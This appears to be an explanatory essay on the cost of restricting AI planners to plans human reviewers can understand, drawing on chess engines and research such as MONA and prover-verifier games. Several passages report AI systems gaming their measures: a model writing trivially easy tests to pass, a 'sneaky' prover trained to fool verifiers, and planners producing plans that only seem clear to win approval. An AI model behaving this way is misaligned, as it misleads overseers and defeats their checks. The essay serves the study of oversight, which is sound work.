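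It also matters how many decisions remain after approval. Reviewers can inspect a finished bridge design, but a quiet chess move begins a plan whose later moves depend on the opponent. The reviewer has to judge or trust each new step if the planner carries on, and if the planner leaves, a sound plan can fail because nobody else knows how to continue it. A small trial that people can undo helps in either case, if the result arrives soon enough to be useful.

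Several checks together may be decisive even if no single one is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a claim only because it has passed checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three of them at most 0.8% of the time. If all three share a blind spot, it can pass up to 20% of the time, and asking the same planner three times for reassurance is closer to this case.

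Under favorable conditions, a reviewer with imperfect judgment can also gain a lot by choosing among many plans. If the plans' true quality follows a bell curve and the reviewer's scores have a correlation of ρ with it, the reviewer's expected gain over an average plan is ρ times a perfect judge's. With a hundred plans, a perfect judge would pick one about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and a reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 would pick one about 1.25 better. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports a simulation with 4,096 candidates in which a reviewer with that correlation achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same for the plans the reviewer likes best. A planner trained to win approval will tend to produce plans whose flaws the reviewer can't see, and then the highest-scoring plan may be one of the worst.

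## What the gap implies for the cost of keeping plans understandable

Reviewers who turn down every plan they can't follow will reject some that would have worked better than anything they accept. How much people lose this way over time depends on how fast reviewers learn and how fast planners improve.

### Separating the planner from those who choose

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues against giving a large task to one AI system that both plans and acts. In an open agency, several AI models propose different plans, other models criticize and compare them, and people use those comparisons to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors report what happens.

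Planners in this arrangement have to write their plans down because another system must act on them. Drexler expects people will often be able to read the plans too, and calls poorly explained ones "good candidates for rejection". Under a stricter rule, nobody could carry out a plan unless reviewers understood it well enough to judge it without taking the planner's word.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar restriction while a system is still learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards any sequence of actions that ends well, including sequences that no person can follow. A MONA agent in situation s instead learns to choose the action a that maximizes

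rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Actual later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing from a long-range strategy unless the overseer sees the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the price. The agent won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but it won't learn excellent ones either. *MONA* has a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), in which agents that learned from a trained model of the overseer's approval fell short of what they could have achieved. Longer training might fix this, or it might bring back the bad strategies.

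### Three cases

Let A be the set of plans the planner can produce, U the set of plans the reviewers understand, and V(p) the value of plan p. The legibility cost is

C = max{V(p) : p in A} − max{V(p) : p in both A and U}.

The first term is the value of the best available plan, and the second is the value of the best plan that reviewers understand. Teaching enlarges U, which raises the second term. A better planner raises the first term and can also raise the second by finding better plans among those reviewers already understand. The cost is therefore not the same as the difference in skill between planner and reviewers, especially where people can check a plan they could not have devised.

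In the earlier example, a planner leads an opponent by 400 Elo points when it can play any move and by 100 when it can play only moves its reviewers understand. The opponent never improves, and the unrestricted planner gains 40 points a year. The table shows where the planner stands after ten years for three speeds of human learning.

| Yearly gain from understood moves | Lead with any move | Lead with understood moves | Cost in Elo | Cost in points per hundred games |
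|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 100 | 300 | 27 |
| 60 (faster than the planner) | 800 | 700 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 40 (same pace) | 800 | 500 | 300 | 4.3 |
| 10 (slower) | 800 | 200 | 600 | 23 |

If reviewers learn faster than the planner improves, the Elo loss from using only moves they understand falls to zero after 15 years. If they learn at the same pace, as when people trail an engine by a fixed number of years, the loss stays at 300 indefinitely. If they learn more slowly, it doubles in ten years, but people still get better plans every year. In that case, the planner's score with understood moves alone rises from 64 to 76 points per hundred games against the opponent.

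Measured in game points, however, the cost in the slow case rises slightly for a couple of years and then falls, reaching 23 points per hundred games after ten years. It can fall because the unrestricted planner already scored 91 at the start and could gain at most 9 more points, while the restricted planner could gain 36. The cost falls only if reviewers keep learning. If the lead with understood moves stayed at 100 Elo points, the cost would climb to 35 points per hundred games by the tenth year.

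If there is no ceiling on how good plans can get, people who learn slowly can fall further behind even as they improve. Suppose the best available plan for a business earns $10 million a year now and $30 million in ten years, while the best plan its managers understand earns $8 million now and $16 million then. Their earnings double, but the amount they forgo each year grows from $2 million to $14 million.

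If understanding kept pace with playing strength, human understanding of chess would have grown slowly, because the best players have improved so little since the early 2010s. Researchers could directly measure the playing strength lost by keeping plans understandable if they let grandmasters veto every engine move they couldn't justify and counted the rating points the engine lost. Repeating this every few years with the newest engine would show whether the loss was growing or shrinking. Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo gives only a hint of the loss's size, because he gave back some of the points to reach positions he could manage.

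### What readable solutions cost in accuracy

Researchers have measured something close to the legibility cost in language models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In the ideal outcome, two conditions hold:

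- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one that a similar prover wrote to fool it.

The researchers had the prover play two roles. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In each round, they first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. They then trained the prover against the improved verifier, so a trick that worked in one round would usually fail in the next.

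For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. A later paper puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, so the prover with legible solutions was about 20 percentage points less accurate.

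This figure may be too high. The prover's written solution had to serve as both its own working and a proof for the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a model could do better if it worked in its own way and a second model then rewrote the result. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with smaller models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for convincing the verifier when the solver was right and penalized it for convincing the verifier when the solver was wrong.

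The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in roughly the older way scored only 22.3%. On this evidence, using a separate model to make the solutions readable barely reduced accuracy. However, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their version of the older method gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

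A translator can also make a move understandable only if the move has a short justification. A correct answer to a school problem has a short derivation, but a quiet chess move may have no short justification. If so, keeping chess plans understandable would still mean giving up some playing strength, however good the translator was.

The size of the gap between prover and verifier also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poor settings may explain both failures. If they don't explain the failure with the smallest verifier, reviewers who fall too far behind might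 lose both the best plans and this way of making plans readable.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, asked them to finish the problem, and averaged their success over prefixes of different lengths. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to be less useful to weak ones (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh in usefulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. Twelve models are too few to establish a general law, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's result suggests that strong reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow.

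Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also take more computing time. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly. Its reasoning became less complete and less readable, and another model's rating of it on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Harder reasoning may take more computing time to keep readable.

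### Engines built for weaker partners

A plan's value can depend on who carries it out. A player who copies an engine's move often can't find the right follow-up, and then a weaker move would have been better. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built chess engines for this situation in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024).

In the tag-team game used by Hamade and colleagues, each side has a strong engine and a weak one, which play without consulting each other. A coin flip before every move decides which of them plays it. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, trained on games by people rated about 1100 online. The standard strong partner was a version of Leela rated roughly 3050. The researchers replaced Leela on one side with engines that took Maia's habits into account.

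The most successful of these considers the next two turns, the opponent's and then its own side's. Either turn may fall to a strong or a weak player, which gives four equally likely combinations, and the engine picks the move m that maximizes

¼ × [w(m, 00) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 11)].

Here w is the chance of winning, 0 stands for a turn by the weak player, and 1 stands for a turn by the strong player. Another engine searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, and a third is Leela with extra training on tag-team games.

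| Engine | Score in tag-team chess against Leela's team | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over who moves next | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Searches with Maia's predictions | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Leela with tag-team training | 55.0% | 12.5% |

Judging by its scores, the first engine is about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela when it plays alone, but its team is about 120 points stronger than Leela's. All three approaches also won at hand-and-brain chess, with scores between 55 and 60%. In that game, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. So when people may have to take over partway, a planner can produce better results by giving up some of its own strength. In such cases, an estimate of how much legibility worsens results is too high if it assumes the planner will carry out every plan to the end.

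The results are less encouraging about understanding, because a weak partner can follow up a move well without knowing why it was good. Some of the gain also came from leading the opposing team's weak player into errors. A version of the first engine designed only to help its own partner still won, scoring 57%, but one designed only to trick the opposing weak player scored 62.5%.

The engines also needed an accurate model of their partner. When the partners were models of 23 individual players, an engine that assumed a generic player of similar strength had a median score of 53.3%. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, which makes quite different mistakes from Maia, engines designed for Maia lost.

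Later work fills some of these gaps. Hamade and colleagues used only simulated partners, whereas *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play hand-and-brain chess with an AI teammate and choose repeatedly which role to take. It examines how people divide the work, not whether a specially designed partner helps them win. To partner with experts, an engine needs a good model of how they choose moves. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, improved such a model by adding Stockfish's evaluations of the moves the model rated likely. This raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast games by people rated above 3000 online.

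*AgentBaton* (2026) examines when a weaker model can take over a software task that a stronger one has begun. In one example, the weaker model took over 45% of the way through, when the program and its tests already existed, but it failed because file names containing spaces still caused an error. It succeeded when it took over at 60%, after the stronger model had reproduced and fixed the error. Handovers tended to work once there was code that ran, tests had given useful feedback, and the remaining work was narrow. Reviewers could ask for the same things before approving a plan they may have to finish themselves.

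### Whether teaching can keep up

Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that AI systems should teach people so that human understanding doesn't fall further behind. The system would keep track of what a person knows and finds confusing, and use this to decide what to explain next. Their chess example is a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, invent a name for an idea that humans lack, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone.

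This proposal has no experimental support, but it points to a weakness in any forecast based on the chess record, because top players learned from engines that provided moves and numbers but were not designed to teach. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the lines engines recommend are often too complicated for most players to follow. A planner that taught well could make U grow faster. A stronger planner might also teach better, in which case reviewers would learn faster as the planner improved.

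Some tools for this exist. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares two candidate moves and describes in plain language what becomes true after one but not the other. It tests its ideas by how well they separate good positions from bad, without checking that the engine used them. A reviewer may not need the engine's own reasons if the explanation also holds in new positions. Whether such explanations lower the cost of keeping plans understandable depends on whether reading them helps people judge unfamiliar moves. Kim and colleagues expect this kind of teaching to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation depends on the person in it.

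### Whether competition allows a growing cost

The argument against accepting a growing disadvantage to keep plans understandable is that a competitor won't accept it. In the example with slow learning, the restricted planner did better every year against an opponent that did not improve. Against a rival using the same planner without restrictions, its expected score would start at 15 points per hundred games and fall to 3 within ten years. A company or an army in that position would be under great pressure to drop the restriction, however much its own plans had improved.

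Commenters on Drexler's proposal had a related worry that an open agency might be too slow to stop a hostile system and too expensive for many commercial uses. One defender guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware, but thought that companies liable for the harm their systems cause would still pay for it. The history of freestyle chess is a mild warning. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, players first contributed their own strategic judgment, then moved toward managing increasingly autonomous engines.

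Competition doesn't always reward the strongest planner. Human chess survives as a profession because federations ban engine help during games, so no player loses by relying on their own understanding. This works because everyone accepts the same rule and officials can catch some cheats. A similar agreement among companies or governments would be harder to police. Many plans also have no direct rival. A city that approves only flood defenses its engineers understand is no worse off when another city builds better ones.

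Even with rivals, the rule may be worth its cost if the plans it blocks sometimes fail badly. Suppose V leaves out rare disasters, each of which would do damage D, and that they happen with probability p under unrestricted plans and q under understood ones. The rule pays when

(p − q) × D > C.

With the business figures above and a disaster that costs $1 billion, the rule is worth paying $2 million for if it lowers the yearly risk of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. At $14 million, it must lower the risk by more than 1.4 points. The rule can still be justified as its cost grows, but only if reviewers prevent more harm. Farquhar and colleagues reasoned similarly in January 2025 when they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

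### Where the comparison with games is weak

Chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, but people who ask for a plan often know only roughly what they want. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose turning these rough aims into documents or other records that people can inspect and that limit what an AI system may do. Outside games, reviewers have this extra work to do before they can judge whether a plan is good.

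The lack of a clear score affects the formula. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that people could trust the move because Go's scoring exactly matches what the players want. When a score only roughly matches what people want, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the scoring.

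In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did much better on proper tests the researchers had held back. Someone who trusted the measured scores would have concluded that keeping plans understandable made the result worse, when the restriction had improved it.

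Practice is also scarcer outside games. A chess player can check thousands of positions with an engine in a year, whereas a hospital may reorganize once in a decade and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. This suggests that reviewers will learn more slowly than chess players. But Drexler considers board games a natural fit for a single fast-moving agent and contrasts them with projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Different specialists can judge parts of those projects, and the planner can explain them in words. People may therefore understand a larger share of good factory plans than of good chess moves.

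Unlike a chess engine, a planner may be trained to win people's approval, and it may then produce plans that only seem clear. In a pilot study with some design flaws, Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Kim and colleagues accept that their kind of teaching may not suit a model that deceives its users. They suggest that researchers question such a model while altering its internal workings, which would make false explanations harder to keep consistent. Without some check of this kind, reviewers could approve more and more of a planner's best plans without understanding them any better, and the legibility cost would appear to fall.
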